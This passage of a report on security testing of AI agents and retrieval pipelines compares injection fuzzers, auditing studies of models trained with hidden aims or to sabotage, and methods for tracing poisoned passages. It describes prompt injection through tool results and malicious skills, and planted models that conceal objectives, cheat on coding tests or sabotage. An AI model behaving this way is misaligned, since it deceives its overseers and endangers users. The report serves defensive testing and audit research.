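The 33-point gap with GPT-4.1 reflects more than the value of traces, because VeriGrey also used the user's task when it varied its test texts and the black-box baseline did not. Zhang and colleagues switched off each feature separately, which allows a rough comparison of all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of all goals completed, then the percentage of hard goals completed. Most hard goals need more steps or involve more sensitive actions.

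| | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Without the user's task | 37.7% (hard: 11.3%) | 44.0% (hard: 13.4%) |
| With the user's task | 59.6% (hard: 21.6%) | 70.7% (hard: 43.3%) |

Removing only the traces from the full system lowered the overall score by 11.1 points, while removing only the user's task lowered it by 26.7. (Zhang and colleagues print 25.8, which does not match their own totals.) Adding only the traces to the baseline raised the score by 6.3 points. Traces therefore account for about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the full system when the tester does not know the task, and about a third when it does.

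On hard goals, traces helped much more when the tester knew the user's task. They added 21.7 points for a tester who knew it, doubling the score, but only about 2 points for one who did not. One plausible reason is that an agent that ignores a test text produces the same uneventful trace every time, which gives the fuzzer no guidance. Once a text has some effect, the trace can show how far the agent got. This resembles the four-byte signature, where feedback helps because it rewards partial progress towards a goal that takes several steps.

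The top-left figures deserve some caution because they come from a tool that Zhang and colleagues built and modelled on AgentVigil, a published black-box fuzzer whose code was not available. Their tool may differ from VeriGrey in other ways, so the two comparisons that remove part of the full system are cleaner than those with the baseline.

A tester can also learn the user's task without seeing inside the agent. The retailer's tester could read the help page to learn what customers usually ask. Most of VeriGrey's advantage over "black-box" testing therefore came from information that a black-box tester could also have had.

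Results on a real product are consistent with this, though the sample is tiny. In a test of Gemini CLI with one user task and ten unauthorised goals, VeriGrey achieved nine of the goals and the baseline six. Both failed on one goal, but a count of successes misses a difference in how the agent responded. It ignored the baseline's texts every time, whereas it often tried to comply with VeriGrey's and in one run carried out part of the goal.

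### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4.1 and the other models in VeriGrey's main comparison are old, and no direct replication on current models appears to exist. Zhang and colleagues also tested somewhat newer models with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users can extend with downloaded skills. They started with ten malicious skills, only one of which worked in its original form. VeriGrey found working variants of all ten with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The newer models were therefore still vulnerable, but the test included no black-box comparison, so it doesn't show whether the traces helped.

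*T-MAP* (2026) separately compares methods, mainly on GPT-5-mini. It tests harmful requests from the user rather than instructions hidden in a tool result, so it doesn't replicate VeriGrey. Each method could send 300 requests in each of five tool environments. The researchers divided possible attacks into 64 categories and counted the categories in which a method's best request led the agent to complete the harmful action. A language model judged the results.

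| Method | Average share of categories |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts without traces | 10.0% |
| Refining each request from its own trace | 15.6% |
| Varying the most successful requests without analysing traces | 32.5% |
| Varying successful requests with trace analysis | 57.8% |

Traces helped in both pairs of methods, but the simpler method with traces did much worse than the better search without them. How a tester uses a trace evidently matters at least as much as having one. Adding trace analysis to the better search raised the score by 25 points on average. The gain ranged from about 8 points when the agent ran code to 36 when it used email or a messaging service. Traces had a smaller effect in VeriGrey, although the two studies measured different things.

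### Flaws that need several tools

Some flaws appear only when one tool passes its result to another. In an example from *ChainFuzzer*, a user asks an agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the system. The danger in EchoLeak also came from a combination of steps.

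ChainFuzzer first reads the source code of each tool to find risky operations, such as running a command or querying a database, that the tool's input can influence. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that input, and a language model discards combinations that no realistic task would need. Next, it runs the agent and compares the trace with the intended chain of tools. If they differ, it revises the request and tries again, until the agent follows the chain in five consecutive runs. Like directed fuzzing, this search aims at a chosen target, whereas VeriGrey rewards any new behaviour. ChainFuzzer is labelled grey-box, but it isn't purely so, because the tester needs the tools' source code.

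The researchers applied it to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them, all running on GPT-5.1. They extracted 2,388 possible chains and got the agents to follow 2,213 of them reliably. They report 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (82.74%) need more than one tool. Each application took 3.4 hours on average, and the first finding typically came within 20 minutes.

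The proportion among all flaws in these applications could be quite different from 82.74%, because ChainFuzzer was designed to find chains and looked for only five well-known kinds of software flaw. Still, 302 is a large number of findings for a tester to miss by checking tools one at a time.

Traces seem to have been important for making the agents follow a chain. On a sample of 200 chains, the initial requests worked in 27% of runs and the revised ones in 95%. When the researchers removed the revision step, the number of vulnerabilities found fell from 365 to 96. But they did not test a version that revised its requests without seeing the traces, so some of the improvement may have come simply from trying again.

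### How the researchers confirmed the findings

*ChainFuzzer* relies on automatic checks to confirm its findings, with a different rule for each kind of flaw. For a database flaw, for example, text that the tester controlled had to reach the query, and the tester had to see an effect such as unexpected extra rows. The rule for command execution, which accounts for 121 of the 365 findings, was weaker and required only that the tester's text reach the operation that runs commands. The researchers checked their sample of 200 chains by hand and found 183 entirely correct, but they were checking the connections between tools, which can be correct without creating a vulnerability. They report no confirmation from the applications' developers.

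Whether a finding breaks a security rule also depends on who supplied the dangerous text. In 225 cases the tester played a malicious user, and in the other 140 the text came from outside material such as a web page. In 82 findings that met the weaker rule, the evidence is that a user's own text reached a command. This may be what the user installed the agent to do if it runs on their own computer, but on a server that many customers share, it could expose all of them. *ChainFuzzer* assumes remote, hosted agents, but several of the applications can run in either setting.

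The 365 findings are therefore better evidence of reproducible, dangerous paths than of 365 broken security rules. The retailer could more easily tell whether its own assistant had broken a rule, because it knows its own policy. A program could compare the recipient of every email in the trace with the address on the account, and any mismatch would be a violation, whoever caused it.

There appears to be no direct replication of *ChainFuzzer* either, but a later study covers far more tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026) analyses 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It distinguishes the problems its analysis flagged from those it confirmed by running the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

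## Whether knowing more leads testers to the flaw

The weak form of the claim predicts that testers who know more about a system will find its flaws more often. VeriGrey's results were one test of this, and knowing the user's task helped more than traces did. Researchers who look for hidden behaviours in language models have tested many more kinds of knowledge, although they mostly look for unwanted tendencies rather than broken security rules.

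### A hidden aim and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Teams who did not know this then investigated the language model with different kinds of access. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams discovered the aim.

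*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the aim with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or idea. *Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests cannot support the safety claims regulators now ask for, describes what appears to be the same game. It reports that teams with tools for examining the model's internals did materially better than the team that had no access to data. These teams differed in both tools and access to data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Four teams are also too few to rule out a difference in skill.

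People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it in July 2025 with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that both the data search and the internal tools were key to its successes. In one run, the agent used an internal tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did. As the weak form predicts, a partial view of the model's internals suggested what to test next.

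The agent also tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of that gain could come from the extra attempts alone. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. Anthropic also developed the agent on the model it used for the test, so both rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

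### Twelve tools and 56 models

In February 2026, *AuditBench* used 56 models instead of one. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each behaviour had four versions, one for each combination of two ways of training it in and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

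An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration and more than 11,000 overall.

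| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the tester has begun, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
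| Changing the model's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. A helper wrote a varied set of inputs, ran the model on all of them and returned the results together. This helper seems to have mattered more than the techniques, which were no better than ordinary chat without it. The limit on run length counted only text the agent wrote, so an agent with the helper could see many more of the model's replies within the same limit. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much testing each agent did.

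The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. On models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

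Averages like these could hide flaws that only an internal tool finds. The researchers give two relevant examples. In the first, a model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two helper-based tools. In the second, the model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but generating the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The internal tools found nothing in either example that the best black-box tools missed.

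The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right. A list of ten common failings might include flattery by luck, and an owner who received such a list would have to check every item. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how much to trust a single report.

In a simpler test with a better control, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that black-box methods worked better. The researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Evidence from the trained model's internals usually improved the guesses, but the best black-box methods improved them more, with success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret.

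For the control, the researchers extracted the same kind of internal evidence from a model that had never learned the secret. This evidence generally made no difference or made the guesses worse, except on a task that the original model could already partly do. The improvement therefore came from real information about the particular model, not from just any plausible-looking list of internal features. The control also suggests that irrelevant evidence can be worse than none, which helps explain some of the stranger results in *AuditBench*.

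### Having evidence and using it

Some tools in *AuditBench* produced good clues when the researchers examined their output separately, but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that agents made poor use of their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it. Agents that could begin the model's reply often supplied words the model would probably have chosen anyway, so they learned little from the rest of the reply.

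Tools also distracted agents from work that would have succeeded. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. They detected a model that deferred too readily to its users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they detected an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. The attempt to make models more honest did more harm, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agents investigated those confessions.

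The last reason is that testers still have to infer the flaw from a clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the flaw, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

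A person reading traces of the retailer's support assistant could make the same mistakes. Someone looking for rude replies would overlook the misdirected email.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a clear case of an auditor collecting evidence and then failing to report it. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two harmless ones, and ran a version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs, and average scores did no better. The auditor had lost the evidence while condensing the conversations, many of which showed milder faults.

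A human auditor then read the conversations with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. The auditor had co-written the paper and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced reader might have failed. The saboteurs also did little to hide. Even so, the same conversations led to either one detection or three, depending on who read them and how.

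A summary can also contain too little detail to help. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had language models look for defects in the tasks that researchers use to test AI agents. For one set, the researchers also gave the models short summaries of how agents had carried out the tasks. With the summaries, the share of known defects found by at least one of five models rose from 83.3% to 87.5%, a difference of one defect, and two of the models did worse. The extra material was more useful on another set, where the models could read the complete programs that agents had written.

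### Whether planted behaviours resemble real flaws

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, and real flaws may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This training can leave traces inside the model that an ordinary flaw would not, and tools that examine the model's internals may be detecting those traces.

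Szablewski and colleagues tested this objection. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' replies. If the training method didn't matter, internal tools should have found a quirk about as easily in one version as in another.

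The tools' success depended partly on how a model had learned its quirk. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. It led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time on average when the researchers had trained the quirk in directly, but only 16.3% of the time when a second model had learned the quirk by imitating the first. Models that learned their quirk through a modified version of their normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise, were often among the hardest to read. The order of the methods also changed from one quirk to another, so researchers can't simply apply a correction. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

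Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. For an early draft, they trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret, and internal tools were "unrealistically effective" on one of them. They then retrained the models with unrelated conversations mixed in. Szablewski and colleagues found, however, that such mixing does not reliably make a quirk harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of how realistic a model with a planted quirk is and finds that they correlate with how well auditors do on it, though it does not establish that realism causes the difference.

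Researchers can also study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd replies from ordinary models, mostly to prompts from real conversations. They looked for the cause of each reply by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently based its description on the names rather than the arithmetic.

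The researchers then asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent either read only the conversation or could also use one of three internal tools, all of which had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for the two models studied and for agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. For one tool, the researchers found the connection stated explicitly for just 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.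 These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour. But they make it risky to assume that a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours will also succeed on natural ones.

The usual defence of planted flaws is that auditors can't be scored without them. Anthropic accepts that its planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but points out that they provide a known answer for measuring how much an auditor found. The defence is right about detection rates, which the strong form of the claim needs.

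The argument for planting flaws is less convincing when the aim is to compare testers, which is all that the weak form needs. Two testers can examine the same real system and be compared by how many confirmed flaws each finds, even if nobody knows how many remain. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they scored predictions about natural behaviours against the measured effect of each edit. Planting a flaw doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *AuditBench*, whether internal tools helped or did harm depended on how the flaw was planted, so a different mixture of models could have changed the ranking.

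Security testers have a further reason for caution, because these studies planted tendencies inside a model, while many flaws in a pipeline lie in its ordinary code or in the connections between parts. But such flaws are easier to plant realistically. If the code that looks up orders doesn't check the customer's account, the tester faces the same flaw whether an engineer forgot the check or a researcher removed it.

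### Predicting flaws from a model's coding habits

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes language models make when writing software, so they didn't need to plant flaws. They asked whether a model repeats its mistakes regularly enough that someone who knows them could predict the weaknesses of a new program without reading the code. This matters to the retailer if a model wrote some of the shell around its assistant.

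The researchers had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write five kinds of web applications, such as online shops and blogs. Two standard code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, then listed each application's weaknesses. From one group of applications, the researchers learned which weaknesses each model tended to produce with each visible feature. They used these patterns to predict the scanners' findings in other applications from visible features alone, and compared the results with the same number of random predictions.

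| Scanner | Applications with at least one correct prediction | With random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 69.4% | 10.1% |
| Semgrep | 72.5% | 20.3% |

A few common weaknesses could have produced a gap like this, so Kordonsky and colleagues removed the three most frequent Semgrep findings from both the predictions and the answers. The success rate was then 63.6%, compared with 18.3% for random predictions, which means common weaknesses did not fully explain the gap. The predictions also remained useful for a kind of application that the researchers had left out when learning a model's habits.

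In the most informative control, the predictions were based on the wrong model's habits and covered an average of 16.4 percentage points less of Semgrep's findings. The right model's habits covered 1.36 times as much as the wrong model's, so a tester who had misidentified the model would still have predicted nearly three-quarters as many of the findings. Much of the useful knowledge was probably about how language models in general write web applications, and a smaller part was specific to each model.

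Random predictions are also a weak baseline. An experienced security tester already has a good idea of which weaknesses to expect behind a login page, and these figures don't show whether predictions based on the models' habits would be better than the tester's own. The main score again required only one correct prediction per application. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the most accurate predictions, only about 54% of them matched something the scanner had found.

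A scanner's finding is also not necessarily a vulnerability. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns, but they did not establish how many of these an attacker could exploit. The study supports using a model's record to decide which code to review first. The retailer has the code, so it could order the work this way with little effort, but a reviewer would still have to confirm every item.

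### Which knowledge helped

Specific knowledge of what the system does or how it tends to fail helped most reliably. In VeriGrey, this was knowledge of the user's task, and in Slater and colleagues' audits of coding agents, it was a good description of the failure. Records of a model's coding habits helped with web applications, and searching the training data helped in the game with the hidden aim.

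Specific knowledge may help testers little if it doesn't lead them to the right test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who knew when a hidden behaviour occurs detected nothing with fixed tests. Auditors who knew whom the behaviour served sometimes detected it, but no single method worked for them in more than 17% of attempts.

Help with writing tests often helped testers as much as knowledge of the system did. The helper model in *AuditBench* is one example, and some evidence suggests that people benefit in the same way. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a generative AI system fail, with and without an AI assistant that suggested scenarios. With the assistant, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, while the number of attempts rose much less. But only 30 people did better with the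 assistant, while six did worse and 35 had no success with or without it.

Evidence from inside the model has the weakest record relative to the access it requires. It sometimes gave auditors a good hypothesis, as with the bottled water, and Cywiński and colleagues' control shows that it can contain real information. But it helped less than the best black-box methods in both studies that compared them on planted behaviours, and it gave no measurable help with natural ones. Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access may still be right for questions that no conversation with the model can settle, but these studies mostly didn't ask such questions.

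Better auditors might get more out of the same evidence. *AuditBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, and expects the gap between having evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve. Karvonen and colleagues' results give one reason to doubt that better agents will be enough. They used much stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each internal tool, but the tools still did not improve the predictions.

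## Locating the faulty part and confirming the finding

A failed test shows that something in the pipeline went wrong, but the owner still needs to know which part to repair. Suppose a tester logs in to the support assistant, asks about a late parcel and gets a reply describing someone else's order. The order look-up may have accepted a stranger's order number, the document search may have returned a staff file, the memory may have kept a note from another account, or the model may have invented the order. The reply could look the same in all four cases, but each would need a different repair.

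### Testing each part without the model

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the parts around the model separately. To test retrieval, the tester searches the index directly with different users' credentials and checks that each user gets only the passages that the original documents' permissions allow. To test the tools, the tester sends requests straight to the code that controls access to them. For example, the tester could use one test account's login to request another test account's order. Neither test involves the model, so the results should vary much less than the assistant's replies, and a few direct requests may reveal a fault that would take dozens of conversations to notice.

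Documents need their own test, because pasting text into a prompt skips the steps that normally bring it there. The tester can reuse the harmless test document from the mapping stage, provided they confirm that a direct search returns it before checking how the model handles it. Otherwise, they might credit the model with ignoring a document it never received.

| Test | Result | Where to start the repair |
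|---|---|---|
| Search the index as an ordinary customer | It returns a "staff only" passage | The search's permission check, or the step that copies labels into the index |
| Request another test account's order directly from the look-up tool | The tool returns it | The look-up code |
| Upload a harmless test document by the normal route | A direct search never finds it | The upload, indexing or ranking of documents |
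| Ask the assistant about that document | The document reaches the prompt, but the reply gets it wrong | The model, or the way the pipeline assembles the prompt |
| Restrict or delete the document | The search still returns it | The index or a temporary store |

If a search run for a customer returns a staff-only passage, the search has failed even if the model never mentions the passage, because the data "has already left the trust boundary" (OWASP AI Exchange). Whether the model reveals the passage also varies between runs, so a customer who keeps asking may eventually see it.

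A permission fault can be mistaken for a fault in the model, because the model wrote the offending reply. If the retailer instructed the model never to discuss other customers' orders, disclosures would probably become rarer and the next few tests might pass, but the search would still give the model the same files. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that many retrieval failures come from configuration, such as permissions that don't carry over to the index, and that testing with prompts alone won't catch them.

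Separate tests can't replace a test of the whole pipeline. In EchoLeak, each part did something useful, and the danger came from the combination.

### Tracing a reply to a passage

If the leaked order number appears in one retrieved passage and nowhere else in the prompt, the tester can find the source with a text search of the trace alone. Finding the source is harder when the model has paraphrased it or combined several sources. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke in a Reddit comment.

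The obvious method is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same reply:

contribution of passage i = P(reply | all passages) − P(reply | all passages except i)

Removing one passage at a time fails if two passages could each have produced the reply, because the other one remains. Giving the model only one passage at a time fails if the reply depends on two passages together. For instance, the model might need one staff file that links a complaint number to a customer's name and another that links the same number to an order to work out what that customer bought.

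TracLLM deals with both problems by testing passages in groups. It scores each group with several methods, including one that averages the effect of adding a passage to many combinations of the others. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups and splits them until only single passages remain. This takes a lot of computing, so *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how much each word of the input influences the reply. It averages only the five highest weights in each passage, because most words carry little information. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, because passages that support the same answer tend to divide the model's attention between them.

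The researchers planted false information or hidden instructions in the text given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then used each method to estimate which five passages contributed most to the wrong answer. The table shows the results on one dataset for each type of planted text, with the average time per reply.

| Method | Planted false passages that it found | Time | Passages named that contained a hidden instruction | Time |
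|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 27% | 27 s | 17% | 192 s |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 68% | 1 s | 22% | 2 s |
| Give the model one passage at a time | 77% | 2 s | 94% | 4 s |
| TracLLM | 80% | 135 s | 94% | 404 s |
| AttnTrace | 95% | 8 s | 99% | 22 s |

Giving the model one passage at a time did almost as well as TracLLM here, with a small fraction of the computation. But when two planted passages had to work together, TracLLM found 91% to 95% of them, while the simpler method found only 14% to 36%. In a later comparison, AttnTrace matched or beat TracLLM on such pairs and was much faster. The same research group developed both tools and ran these comparisons, so an independent test would be useful.

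A method that always lists five passages will include some that weren't responsible when fewer than five were. When one false passage had been planted, TracLLM included it in the list 92% of the time, along with at least four that nobody had planted. A person therefore has to read the list. AttnTrace also needs attention weights, which the retailer's vendor does not provide. In that case, Wang and colleagues suggest running an open model on the same text, but this shows which passages would have influenced the open model, and the retailer's model may have relied on others.

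*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method for finding the planted passages behind a wrong answer without access to the model's internals. It starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves five passages and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer, true or not. It then removes the passages that do and searches again, until it has five that don't. Across three kinds of attack and three datasets, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the others. Each passage takes one call to a language model, so a case with five planted passages needs about ten calls or more. The method cannot trace attacks that aim to produce random wrong answers, because such answers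 give little indication of which passages to suspect.

All of these experiments used planted passages that misled the model, whereas the retailer's problem is a true record that the customer should not see. The methods can probably find such a record too, since they look for whatever produced the reply, but someone still has to check who may read it.

After RAGForensics removes the suspect passages, the researchers ask the question again. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. If the wrong answer disappears, it is less certain that the removed passages caused it when replies vary between runs. For example, if the support assistant discloses an order in 15% of runs, a single repeat will show no disclosure 85% of the time even if the tester removed the wrong passage.

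### Reproducing the failure

One real disclosure proves that the assistant can break the rule, but it is poor evidence of how often or why this happens. The tester should first check that the disclosed order exists, since models can invent convincing ones. This is easy if the second test account has an order for an unusual made-up product, which the assistant is unlikely to name by chance.

The tester then repeats the test with the same versions and settings as in production, clearing the memory before each run. The original failure should not count towards the failure rate. The tester noticed it because it was a failure, so including it would make the rate look too high. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report the steps that reproduce a finding along with its failure rate.

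Suppose the assistant discloses the other account's order in 6 of 40 new runs, a rate of 15%. Another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different number, so the tester should also report a range of plausible rates. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. With 60 failures in 400 runs, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 12% to 19%. If testers used this method on many different systems, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

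The retailer doesn't need the extra precision to decide on a repair, because even 7% is far too high for a flaw that exposes customers' purchases. The extra precision would be more useful for comparing two versions of the assistant. The interval also accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for changes in the vendor's model, differences in how customers word the question, or errors in the judge's count of failures.

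### How often the judge is wrong

The judge can be a serious source of error. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. The survey found that most of them were refusals, which the judge had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

Such errors do the most damage when real failures are rare. Let r be the real failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then:

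share of reported failures that are real = sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

*Agentic Security* estimates that, on modern models, simple pattern matching catches about 90% of real failures and wrongly flags about 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 replies are real failures, it will catch 45 of them but also flag 285 of the 950 harmless replies. Only 14% of the 330 flagged replies will be real failures.

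Language-model judges can also perform badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers agreed with one automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies to harmful requests that it had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance. For some kinds of request, they nearly all gave the same wrong answer, so adding more judges may not help.

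This is a harder test than most judges face, because the first judge had already screened out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The judges and the models they assessed are also now old. But a tester who relies on a judge's reports of success is relying on the same kind of replies as those in this sample.

Judges seem to do better when they decide whether an agent took a particular action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked two judges' verdicts against the traces and agreed with 94% of one judge's and 98% of the other's. In every error, the judge had reported a success that did not happen. Half of the sampled verdicts were reported successes, so about 12% of the first judge's reported successes and 4% of the second's were false. Reviewers for *Risky-Bench* (2026) changed fewer than 5% of a judge's verdicts on agents, but they were confirming or correcting existing verdicts,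 which may have made them more inclined to agree.

Memory may make judging harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents that carry information between tasks, and a person checked 855 cases. The judge caught 175 of the 177 unsafe replies from agents with memory, but it also flagged 112 safe ones. It did worse at identifying cases in which memory had caused the problem, where 80 of its 161 positive verdicts were wrong. When investigators compare two versions of a system to locate a fault, a mistake in judging either version can produce a false difference.

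The best remedy is to give the judge a narrower question or to do without a judge. *LITMUS* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and its checks of the computer's state agreed with people slightly more closely than its judge of the agents' text did. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses fixed checks on tool calls and sent emails. It uses a language model only to answer a yes-or-no question about a single piece of text, such as the body of an email, and takes the majority of three answers. It also counts a check that crashes as false, which is worth avoiding in a security inspection because a broken test could make the system look safe.

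Fixed checks also need testing. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that simple text matching produced false alarms when a common word appeared in a harmless explanation, but that language models often misclassified legitimate one-word answers as successful attacks. In Erez and colleagues' comparison, the scanner's detectors and a language-model judge disagreed on 1.3% of replies in one category of attack and 97% in another. A judge's results on someone else's test are therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the retailer's test.

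For the support assistant, a program can search each reply for the name of the invented product in the other test account's order. The search would miss a disclosure that didn't name the product, so the tester should also read the replies, and 40 is few enough to read in full.

### Before and after the repair

Suppose the tester now checks each part of the assistant. The look-up tool blocks one test account from seeing the other's order, and the memory is empty. But a direct search with an ordinary customer's login returns a staff file about an earlier complaint, and that file contains the other account's order. The file has a "staff only" label, but the search does not enforce it. The retailer corrects the retrieval permission and changes nothing else. The tester repeats the 40 runs and finds no disclosures.

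Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a difference this large. If the repair had no effect, the six disclosures could have fallen anywhere among the 80 runs. The probability that all six would fall in the first 40 is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) ≈ 0.013

A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result in the other direction, in which all six disclosures come after the repair. This doubles the probability to about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with five disclosures instead of six, the probability would be about 0.055, so one misjudged reply could raise the result above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

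Together with the direct search, this is good evidence that the permission fault caused most or all of the disclosures. Traces could strengthen the case if they showed that the staff file reached the model in all 40 earlier runs and in none of the later ones. The search would then have wrongly returned the file every time in the earlier runs, and the 15% would be the rate at which the model repeated it.

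The result provides little evidence about the model, which may be just as likely as before to repeat a stranger's order if the memory or another document supplies one. The result also does not show that the disclosure rate is now zero, since the Wilson interval for 0 in 40 extends to about 9%. Other staff files may have a different fault, and an old copy of this file may remain in a temporary store.

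A search that returned nothing would also produce 0 disclosures in 40 runs. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing normal use alongside the security tests. In this case, the tester should confirm that customers still get the public page on late deliveries and that staff can still find the complaint file.

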